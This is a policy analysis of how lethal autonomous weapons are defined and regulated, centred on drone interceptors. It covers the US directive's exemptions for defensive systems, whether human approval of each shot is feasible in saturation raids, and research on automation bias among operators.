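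The newest definition comes from the expert group of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that no internationally agreed definition existed. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to United Nations records, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. The text, which is not yet binding, describes a combination of weapons and technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target with force" without intervention by a person operating the system.

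### Where the definitions part

All three definitions share a core element, which the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* identifies as the selection of targets. Selecting targets distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a program that informs a human decision and from a missile sent at a target a person has already chosen.

The CCW text adds the verb "identify", which negotiators had dropped and then restored. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes the worry that the word would narrow the definition. For instance, if an officer declared every object crossing a certain line hostile and left the rest to software, a manufacturer could argue that a person had done the identifying, so the weapon wasn't autonomous. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) therefore adds that a weapon can still qualify as autonomous when a human operator sets the target's parameters. The US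 directive avoids the problem because it defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

Groups of targets are harder to classify. The directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, but a general class, such as one model of aircraft, does not count. According to a United Nations transcript, the CCW chair made nearly the same distinction in September, saying that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. If they name only a class and the system determines which members of it to attack, the system still falls within the definition.

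Suppose an officer sees forty drones approaching on radar, marks them as one raid and gives a single order to engage. Software then assigns and guides every interceptor. Under the directive, this is arguably semi-autonomous, since a person selected the group. But if the defence has only thirty interceptors, the software also decides which ten drones to leave alone, and therefore which buildings are likely to be hit. An order to engage any drone that enters the sector in the next hour looks much the same on the officer's screen, but it makes the system autonomous because the officer has specified a class of targets rather than selected particular drones.

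It can also become unclear which targets belong to a group after the order to attack it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a tank formation that scatters before the attacking drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The problem is worse in the air, where forty tracks may split, cross or merge with those of a second raid within a minute.

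### What the US directive requires

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that American policy requires a human "in the loop", a common claim meaning that a person must approve each engagement. According to Just Security, the US government explained in 2016 that it had left "appropriate" vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the setting.

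A weapon also has to work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It has to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Gavin and colleagues trained a pursuer that caught a hovering drone only about one time in five, which shows why tests against adaptive opponents are necessary. Nearly all the simulated results for learned controllers fall well short of this standard.

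The label also affects how much review a weapon needs. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are many supervised defences against saturation attacks. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer the label "semi-autonomous", though a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

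Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This could be awkward for developers of a learned policy, who may want to retrain it whenever attackers find a new way to dodge. The directive doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a substantial change.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over force. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains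 the best guide. One hint of what the update may contain is the memorandum's definition of "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a supervised weapon can meet without anyone approving its shots.

### Hard cases

Warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, for more than four decades. In its automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, picks out those that meet criteria the crew has set, and fires without another command. The crew can stop it but does not select individual targets, so under the directive it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Only the narrow British and French definitions make an exception for systems with simple rules, though many people call the Phalanx merely automatic because its rules are simple and its targets few.

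An interceptor is clearly semi-autonomous if a person locks it onto one drone before software takes over steering for the last seconds. Weapons that search for a target after launch are harder to classify. The directive accepts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker finds only the selected targets. That is reasonable for a lone Shahed over open country. But in a dense raid, or near friendly interceptors, the seeker may have several drones in view, and the software's choice among them matters much more.

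**Fortem**, an American manufacturer, reported a test in which five of its interceptors caught five incoming drones. Unmanned Airspace's *Fortem completes autonomous drone swarm intercept* gives the company's account, in which one software platform planned, sequenced and coordinated all five interceptions "with no human involvement". If so, and if the software chose its own targets without anyone marking the five drones beforehand, the combined system was autonomous by all three definitions. The account doesn't establish whether anyone could have stopped the interceptors, so the system could have been supervised or unsupervised.

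The test is modest evidence of ability. The attackers flew pre-programmed missions, so they count as a salvo by Kallenborn's criterion, and they never outnumbered the defenders. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, even if the attempts were independent. The account includes no mention of civilian or friendly aircraft that the software had to avoid targeting. Still, coordinating five real aircraft without collisions is harder than anything the academic interceptor teams had done in outdoor flights.

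Fortem's test also shows why the definition of "the weapon" matters, because an interceptor that goes where a central computer sends it doesn't select its own target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and times the strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is persuasive for drone defence, where the same software may direct a gun, a jammer and an interceptor. The CCW text partly reflects this view by covering components that operate together.

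*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish attack drone that chose its target but relied on a map that people had drawn. Such a map is a real form of control because it limits where the weapon may strike. If the map marks only an area, or kinds of object to look for, the drone still selects the target and is autonomous by all three definitions. If people had marked one particular vehicle on it, the drone would be semi-autonomous. The term "human-drawn map" could describe either case, so it isn't enough to classify the drone.

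The table applies the definitions to these cases and to the order against a whole raid.

| Case | US directive | Red Cross | CCW text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Interceptor locked onto one drone by a person | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| One order to engage a particular raid | Arguably semi-autonomous | Unclear | Probably not autonomous |
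| Fortem's test, as the company describes it | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Swedish drone, if the map marked only an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

### The same weapon under different labels

A weapon's abilities do not determine how autonomously an army uses it. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission without help. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which corresponds to supervision. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which is semi-autonomous use. The Israeli Harpy had a reputation for simplicity, but from the early 1990s it could find and attack enemy radars without an operator choosing them, so it was arguably autonomous decades before the current interest in AI.

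An outsider often can't tell which mode a crew used. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this. The lack of a data link proves little, because an operator may have chosen the target before the link was lost. Claims about autonomy in war therefore need evidence of whether a person or the drone chose the target, which wreckage or video of the impact seldom provides.

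Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A drone sold as "autonomous" may take off, follow a target, or choose a target without a pilot. Only the last of these makes it an autonomous weapon.

### Ukraine's interceptors

Ukraine uses interceptor drones on a far larger scale than any of these demonstrations. DroneXL, citing an Economist article, reports that Ukraine destroyed a then-record 1,704 Shaheds in January 2026 and that interceptor drones accounted for 70% of them (about 1,190). Guns, missiles and other means stopped the rest.

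A lower figure, a third of kills by March, is also reported, but it is unclear what it counts. Both figures could be right if the lower one includes decoys, reconnaissance drones and missiles, since 1,190 kills would be a third of about 3,600 targets. This is only a possible explanation, and the 70% figure is better documented, even though it is second-hand. Neither share is an interception rate, because neither includes the drones that got through.

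January's share may also be out of date. Jet-powered Russian drones, which fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, were still new in February, but they made up 64 of the 433 drones in the raid of 1 November. DroneXL puts the top speed of the interceptors then in use at around 350 kilometres an hour, though Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* gives up to 450 for the P1-SUN, one of the main models.

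Kill totals make no distinction between hand-flown and self-steering interceptors, but most of the success seems to depend on pilots. DroneXL names the locally built Sting, at roughly $2,000 to $2,500, as the leading model, ahead of costlier semi-autonomous competitors. It also describes a neurologist and a graphic designer learning to shoot down drones at a range north of Kyiv. Ukraine would have little need to train such civilians if software flew the interceptors. A drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact is probably outside the scope of the US directive, which excludes munitions that operators guide manually.

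The Merops, from a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is more automated. A pilot brings it within sight of the target, and software guides it the rest of the way. If the pilot has picked the Shahed, this is terminal guidance and therefore semi-autonomous, although DroneXL describes it as engaging "autonomously". The Russians noticed that the Merops attacked from below, so they flew Shaheds lower. Then they added random turns every few minutes to confuse the targeting software. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found learned guidance most useful against dodging targets, so better software might recover some of the lost effectiveness.

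Ukrainian developers now want one operator to direct several interceptors. If a pilot needs six minutes (an invented figure) to fly one interceptor to its target, that pilot can attempt five interceptions in half an hour, no matter how many interceptors are waiting. In this case, *m* in the saturation formula is the number of pilots. If software flew each approach and the operator spent one minute choosing and confirming each target, one operator could attempt thirty interceptions in the same time. The real gain would be smaller, because drones in a raid tend to arrive together and the operator would face several decisions at once.

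Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology hub, told Business Insider that several companies were working on this, both through central control of several drones and through direct communication between drones, according to Kyiv Post. Brave1 said central control was closer to deployment. Its stated goal is fully autonomous interception with people kept in the loop "for target control". The directive would class this as a semi-autonomous system if "target control" means that people select the target drones rather than just watch the software select them.

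Ukraine's attack drones seem to be further along. The units To Vima described had already used up to eight linked drones at once. Attacking is easier in one respect, because a building or a trench does not move while the drones coordinate which of them will strike.

### Which decisions software makes today

Detection alarms and tracking are automated almost everywhere, and no definition treats either as the use of force. Missiles, and interceptors such as the Merops, also guide themselves in the last seconds of flight. These automated functions help a crew the most, and people still choose the target.

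Software also selects targets in established close-range defences such as the Phalanx, a gun that its crew turns on where almost anything fast and incoming is a threat. Ukraine's interceptor drones work in more crowded airspace, over cities and among friendly drones, and the published accounts describe people choosing the targets. Individual units may have let software choose them without publicising it.

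Advertising for counter-drone systems exceeds the evidence most on target assignment. Fortem has demonstrated it on a small scale, and the US has chosen Fortem's interceptor as the first purchase in a programme to field counter-drone systems quickly. But the purchase doesn't show that American crews will let the software assign targets without approval. Sprenger (2026) reports in *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones* that the German company Helsing offers two new interceptor missiles for under $100,000 a shot, along with AI software "to organize intercepts". "Organize" could mean that the software draws up a plan for an officer or that it carries one out itself.

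Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who chairs an interceptor brigade's expert council, told The Economist that he looks forward to walls of pilotless interceptors that launch as soon as radar detects a drone, though he said this might sound like science fiction. Identifying drones is probably harder than launching and steering the interceptors. The best simulated systems still confuse missions, and real sensors lose small drones within a few hundred metres. Without a reliable way to tell whose drone it is, automatic launch would be safe only where people have already cleared the sky of everything else.

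## Whether defensive systems are a separate class

A wall of interceptors that launch themselves would be an autonomous weapon by the American, Red Cross and CCW definitions alike, and so would a drone that hunts soldiers. People who want looser rules for the interceptors usually rely on four premises:

1. The targets are objects, so nobody dies when the weapon works properly.
2. The weapon operates around a known place for a short time, so a commander can foresee what it might hit.
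3. The attack has already begun, so software isn't deciding whether to start the violence.
4. Hesitation costs lives, because there are people underneath the drones that get through.

When all four conditions hold, the case for treating defensive systems as a separate class is strong, because a mistaken shot destroys a machine, while a missed one may lead to deaths. A warship's gun firing at missiles in mid-ocean comes close to meeting all four. But a system can be defensive in the ordinary sense without meeting them all. For example, interceptors that guard an unstaffed radar station against a drone that may only be filming it meet the first two at best.

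### The exemption in the US directive

The US directive on autonomous weapons incorporates most of this argument into its review process. An exempt weapon does not need the two rounds of approval by senior officials, but it must still undergo testing and legal review and meet the requirement for appropriate human judgement.

In the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for local defense". Their task must be "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", in one of two settings:

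- "static defense of installations with personnel", even if the weapon is somewhere else and connected by a network
- "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel", such as ships or vehicles

The operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A second exemption covers supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed drones and robotic vessels. It doesn't require the defence to be local or the attack to be urgent, and the fourth premise can't justify it because nobody is on board. A third exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel, and doesn't require supervision.

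The Department of Defense's 2012 version was narrower, exempting only static defence of manned installations, onboard defence of manned platforms, and the non-lethal category. It also ruled out "selecting humans as targets", whereas the 2023 text refers to "materiel targets". The new wording is less strict than it sounds, because the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of materiel as military equipment in general, which includes crewed aircraft and tanks.

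The directive's flow chart omits the words "local" and "static" from its paraphrase of the main exemption, so an official who relied only on the chart could exempt more systems than the text allows. The full text also has odd gaps. Interceptors protecting a convoy of crewed trucks qualify, but the same interceptors protecting infantry on foot arguably don't, because soldiers in a field are neither an installation nor a platform.

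### Who would accept an exception

Any strict rule on autonomous weapons has to address existing air defences. Earlier CCW talks avoided the problem by excluding existing weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That approach exempts the Phalanx because it already exists, but it doesn't help decide how to treat a new interceptor.

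The United States opposes any fixed threshold of human control, so it does not need an international exception for defensive systems. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The paper, by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, suggests that a counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less real-time human input than an attack drone loitering over a city. At the March session, over 70 states supported a binding standard. One version calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and a ship alone at sea is surely a relevant context. Both camps could therefore treat defensive systems more leniently, but they disagree about whether even those systems must meet a minimum level of human control.

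The Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots campaign both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest, whether or not they are defensive. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross proposed that the remaining weapons target only objects that are military by nature, operate within a limited area and time, be used only where no civilians are present, and have human supervision. A ship's gun could meet those conditions, but an interceptor battery in the middle of Kyiv would fail the one about civilians.

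### Objects and people

There are good reasons to distinguish between targeting objects and targeting people. A drone can't surrender or turn out to be a civilian, so software that attacks only drones avoids some of the hardest judgements in war. Some critics also think that a machine's decision to kill a person violates that person's dignity, an objection that doesn't apply to destroying a drone.

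A system meant to destroy objects can still kill people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the operators of an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, because the battery had classified it as an incoming missile. Crewed aircraft are also likely to be nearby when a defensive system is busiest, since air forces send up jets to shoot down drones, as happened during Iran's attack on Israel in June 2025. Senator Gallego's office has asked the Pentagon how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether anyone has assessed the risk of adversaries deliberately causing such incidents. An attacker could try to do this by flying drones close to an airliner's route.

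The best reply is to make the exception narrower than the American one by limiting it to uncrewed objects. The software would need an operator's approval to fire on anything large or fast enough to carry a person. Radar can measure size and speed much more reliably than it can identify allegiance, so this would work well against small drones. It would work less well against Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly about as fast as a propeller airliner and are among the drones that leave crews the least time to react.

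Debris endangers people even when the target is certainly a drone. A Shahed hit over a city can still drop its warhead on somebody. Defenders reply that it was going to explode somewhere anyway, which is fair if it was heading for a block of flats, but not if it was a decoy or was heading for a fuel depot outside town. People can mark areas in advance where the software may not fire, but attackers who work out where these areas are get a safe corridor.

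### A limited place and time

The second premise fits a fixed base, whose commander can learn the local flight schedules and close the airspace. But air defences also travel with armies. *No Base Is Safe*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, lists protecting "maneuver forces and critical assets" among the US Army's air and missile defence tasks. The directive's exemption for platforms would apply to a column of armoured vehicles advancing into enemy territory.

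A defended zone that moves with a column is limited at any one moment, as supporters can say, but the total area it covers grows as the column advances. Interceptors that reach 10 kilometres (an invented figure) cover about 314 square kilometres at a time. Over an advance of 100 kilometres, they cover about 2,314 square kilometres, more than seven times as much, and the commander may know very little about who lives or flies there. Crews could be required to select each target themselves in each new area until they have checked it, but an army on the move would find that rule hard to follow.

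Limits on operating time can also restrict a defensive system less than they seem to. Ukraine destroyed an average of 55 Shaheds a day in January 2026, so a system that its crew switches on only during raids could still be on for much of the winter.

### An attack already under way

The third premise holds only if someone has correctly recognised an attack. That may be easy during a mass raid. It is much harder over American bases, where unauthorised drones have been appearing in growing numbers, because such a drone may be spying or may belong to a careless hobbyist. If software opens fire there, it does decide whether the violence starts. The directive's main exemption covers attempted attacks, so it arguably doesn't extend to a drone that is only taking pictures.

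It is also unclear when an attack begins. A truck preparing to launch drones at a city is already part of one, and destroying it might save more lives than trying to stop its drones later. But software looking for that truck has to distinguish it from other trucks, all of which have people in or near them. The clearest rule is to count the attack as begun only once the drone is in the air, which fits the directive's word "intercept". An army could still strike the truck, but it would have to treat this as an ordinary attack, without the lighter review.

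### The cost of waiting

The value of a quick shot depends on what the target might turn out to be. Let *p* be the probability that a track is an attacking drone, *L* the number of people it would kill if nobody fired, and *M* the number who would die if the track were something else and the defence shot it down. If every shot hits, and debris harms nobody, firing saves lives on average only if

*p* > *M* / (*L* + *M*)

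Suppose *L* is 2. If the alternative is a bird or a delivery drone, *M* is zero, and the defence should fire on the slightest suspicion. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 150 people, it should fire only if *p* is above 98.7%. The argument that hesitation leads to deaths therefore relies mostly on the first premise, that there is nobody in the target, and is weakest when crewed aircraft are flying nearby.

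Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth turned a version of the fourth premise into policy. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, he told reviewers to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a corrected copy dated 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

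The memorandum covers approvals to buy and field equipment, some of which take months, so it supports faster paperwork but has little bearing on whether a person should approve each shot. Recording only the harm caused by waiting would also bias the decision, because approving too early can kill people too. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would help correct this by creating a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version is less specific, and the Senate text may not make it into the final bill.

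### Three senses of "defensive"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "defensive" in three senses, since a weapon can be defensive in one sense and offensive in another. The word can describe the *purpose* of an operation, such as repelling an invasion, the *design* of a machine, such as a gun built to hit missiles, or a particular *use*, in which a weapon stops something on its way to do harm.

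| Case | Purpose | Design | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down drones while the ship supports an invasion | Offensive | Defensive | Defensive |
| An invaded country's interceptor hits a truck that is about to launch drones | Defensive | Defensive | Offensive |
| An invaded country's bomber drone destroys the invader's artillery | Defensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| An invader's attack drone rams a bomber drone heading for its trenches | Offensive | Offensive | Defensive |

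The four premises are mostly about use. They apply equally to an aggressor's air defences, which is uncomfortable but consistent, because neither a drone attacking an invader's ship nor one attacking a hospital has anyone on board.

No one could verify a rule based on purpose. Russia invoked self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and hardly any government describes its own war as aggression.

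Design looks like a more promising way to distinguish defensive systems because inspectors can examine a machine. A gun bolted to a building can't be used in an advance, and a net that tangles rotors does little to a tank. But an interceptor that carries explosives and can chase a dodging drone may also be able to hit a parked vehicle. Its makers could add a software lock that stops it from attacking anything near the ground, but its owner could remove the lock without leaving a visible trace. The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software "can be rapidly reprogrammed". This is sensible when attackers keep changing their methods, but it makes it harder to certify what the weapon will do next year.

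The Phalanx began as a defence against missiles and aircraft, but a later version can also fire at small boats, which have people in them. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), the Pentagon has put one manager in charge of "unmanned offensive and defensive systems". This will make it easier for programmes to share parts and software, though it doesn't prove that the machines are interchangeable.

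Developers who use self-play to train a pursuer also produce a trained evader, even if they want only the pursuer, and the evader is arguably part of an attacker.

The by-product is limited, though. The evader that Tang and colleagues trained, for example, learned only to stay out of the pursuer's view and had no target to reach. It also seems to have specialised in evading its training partner. In simulation, a fixed, scripted pursuer kept it in view 9.5% of the time at the start of self-play, 4% after a little training and 12.3% at the end, so it finished worse against this opponent than it began. The figures are averages of only two training runs. These limits offer some reassurance about the evader as it stands, but much less about a developer who wants to build an attacker, because that developer could keep the simulator and change the reward.

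The directive relies on **use**, exempting a weapon if its developers *intend* people to use it in the permitted way. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require officials to document this judgement, and commanders may not use the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. These are decent internal checks, but they give outsiders almost no assurance because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

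Records would make it easier to verify how a system was used. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep their target-selection data and logic, so an investigator with access could see what the software attacked and why. An enemy or a neutral state wouldn't have that access, but it could still see where interceptors came down. Outsiders would find it very hard to enforce a rule that interceptors may never strike ground targets in autonomous mode, because they couldn't tell the mode from a crater. A ban on striking ground targets in any mode would be much easier to check, though an army short of weapons would be reluctant to accept it.

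### Whether cheap defence steadies a confrontation

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic argument for encouraging defence in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). States often arm because they fear each other, and each one's weapons make the other more afraid. If defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours. Cheap interceptors seem to meet the first condition, but they meet the second only in part, for the same reasons that their design is hard to verify.

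The opposing argument is that a good defence makes it safer to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a side that could stop most of the other's missiles might be tempted to strike first.

Both arguments can be right, depending on who has the defence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state would gain 60 units from a drone attack, lose 50 to retaliation by drones, and use 5 to launch the attack. Suppose also that a good defence stops 80% of incoming drones.

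| Who has the defence | Net result for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 − 50 − 5 = +5 |
| The attacker only | 60 − 10 − 5 = +45 |
| The target only | 12 − 50 − 5 = −43 |
| Both sides | 12 − 10 − 5 = −3 |

If only the attacker has a defence, attacking becomes far more tempting, but it is pointless once both sides have one. Low prices should help, because poorer states can then afford the defence too. But building up stocks and crews takes time, and the side that does so first can attack with unusual safety until the other catches up. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 partly fits this pattern. Israel struck first, and its defences then stopped most of the drones and missiles Iran fired back. Israel had other reasons to strike, so this is weak evidence that having those defences made it more willing to attack.

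Research on the military balance doesn't settle whether defensive systems are a separate class. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not tilted the balance towards attack, because they were vulnerable to air defences and jamming. Those wars came before raids of several hundred cheap drones in a night. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that growing investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later. The saturation formula gives a less encouraging result for drone raids. If a defence can stop 80 drones and 100 arrive, 20 get through, and if both sides double their forces, 40 do.

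Small drones have also been very good at stopping ground attacks in Ukraine, where vehicles that advance in the open seldom get far before a drone finds them. An army whose columns travelled with interceptors could advance again, so a weapon that is defensive in both design and use might bring back the large offensive. Interceptors could also help an attacker at sea. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, spoke of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to slow a Chinese invasion. Cheap interceptors on the Chinese ships would make the invasion easier, even though they would shoot only at uncrewed machines that were already attacking.

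## Human control at machine speed and responsibility for errors

Training can make an air-defence crew hesitate less, but the usual case for letting software fire without approval goes further. It holds that in a large raid people cannot decide fast enough, however well they train. The argument has four premises:

1. In a mass raid, a defence has to make more firing decisions than its operators can make before the drones arrive.
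2. A drone that nobody decides about in time gets through, and may kill people.
3. Software can make these decisions in time, with no more mistakes than the operators would make.
4. The defence should use whichever method leads to fewer deaths.

It follows that software should fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave an early version of the first premise, although he opposes the conclusion. He predicted that combat would often leave people too little time to decide, and that enemies would attack the radio links between weapons and their overseers. Once one country had weapons that worked without oversight, others would have a strong incentive to follow.

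### The time budget

Suppose a radar detects 50 drones 3 kilometres from a base, flying towards it at 30 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. A single operator who needs five seconds to approve each engagement can approve 20 in that time, so the other 30 drones get through even if every interceptor hits.

More generally, let *k* be the number of operators, *R* the detection range, *v* the drones' speed, *a* the time per approval and *g* the time an interceptor needs to reach its target. The crew can approve at most

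*k* × (*R* / *v* − *g*) / *a*

engagements in time. The figure of 20 assumes that *g* is zero. If interceptors need 20 seconds, it falls to 16.

The result depends heavily on the radar's range and the drones' speed. The radar in the Congressional Budget Office's design reaches a little over six miles, which gives an operator more than five minutes against drones flying at 30 metres a second. One operator could approve all 50 engagements with time to spare. Jet-powered drones flying at 450 kilometres an hour would cover 3 kilometres in 24 seconds, leaving time for four approvals at most. The first premise therefore holds for only some raids.

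The five seconds per drone is also a guess, and it matters as much as the radar. In five seconds an operator can read a label and press a button, but can't look up a flight plan or call a neighbouring unit, so approval at that pace mostly means accepting the software's identification. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one operator can assess only three drones in the time available.

Palmas intends the learned policy for target assignment as decision support, with a person who approves or changes its ranked list of targets. But the simulated arena is 200 metres long, so a drone flying straight across it takes less than seven seconds at 30 metres a second and 20 seconds at 10 metres a second. An operator would have time for one to four approvals against 50 drones. The simulation includes no delay for a person, so the 22% reduction in damage was measured for a system that acts without approval.

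### Ways to save time

Adding operators deserves more attention than it usually gets. With interceptors that take 20 seconds to reach their targets, four operators could approve all 50 engagements in the original example. Keeping four on watch day and night would take a much larger crew, but their salaries may cost less than a new weapon. But extra operators can't help when the warning is too short. Against the jet-powered drones, a 20-second interceptor flight leaves four seconds for the decision, less time than one approval takes.

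Operators could also approve targets in groups. Five groups of ten would leave 20 seconds for each decision. But a group may include something that isn't hostile. If each track has an independent 1% chance of not being hostile, the chance of including at least one such track is about 10% for a group of ten and about 39% for a single group of 50. Group approval makes most sense when the evidence covers the whole group, such as when all the drones crossed the front line together. It makes less sense when software has grouped them only by proximity, since a friendly interceptor chasing the drones would also be close to them.

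A commander can instead set limits before the raid. The software might be allowed to fire only inside closed airspace, between midnight and 4 am, and at objects too small to carry a person. If 40 of the 50 drones met those conditions, the operator would have to approve only ten, which takes 50 seconds. This moves most of the decision to a time when people can think about it. But a limit that was sensible at midnight may be wrong by 2 am if a hospital has launched a delivery drone, so somebody has to keep checking the assumptions behind the limits.

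Giving an operator only the power to stop the weapon may be the most demanding form of human control. If software launches at all 50 drones at once and the interceptors need 20 seconds to reach them, an operator who checks one engagement every five seconds can check four before the first impacts. Unless an error is obvious at a glance, the operator can stop it only if it is among those four. The software could list the targets it classified with the least confidence first, but this would not help the operator catch errors made with high confidence.

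Setting limits in advance and requiring individual approval for everything outside them seems the best of these options, because the operator can then spend the available seconds on the unusual tracks.

### What counts as control

*Meaningful human control* requires people to have enough understanding of and influence over each use of force to answer for it. The US directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two standards would place different demands on an operator facing 50 drones.

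Meaningful human control would require the operator to know what the software treats as hostile, how often it is wrong and what else is flying nearby, and to have time to act on a doubt. Someone who presses a button 20 times in 100 seconds to approve shots could fall short of this standard. A commander who had closed the airspace and set narrow limits might meet it without approving each shot, although stricter supporters of the standard would want a person to choose every target.

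Under the American phrase, the commander's decision to switch the weapon on can be enough. The operator might only have to watch the screen, follow the procedures and stop the weapon if it malfunctions. This approach relies less on the operator during the raid and more on the people who tested the system and decided to use it.

Neither phrase is easy to test. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on how well the Patriot air-defence system suited its crews, offers a more practical standard. Under what Hawley calls effective human supervisory control, soldiers make the final decision to fire and do not accept the system's recommendations uncritically. An army could measure this in an exercise by labelling some friendly aircraft as hostile and counting how many its operators approve as targets. If they approve nearly all of them,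 the approval step adds delay and catches few errors.

### Do supervisors catch mistakes?

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

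On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they seem to include trials in which the AI was right. In the researchers' statistical model, which uses only the trials with wrong advice, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

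Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. If the AI was right in about half the trials, as the design implies, people would have rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets' advantage may be partly due to their training, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they got 77% right and the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They also surveyed the groups at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

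For drone defence, the most important feature of the experiment is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An operator working through a list of targets sees the software's answer first and may never form their own. Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

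Other evidence is more encouraging. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. In many of the nine, online workers did unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. Experts doing tasks close to their real work showed much weaker bias or none.

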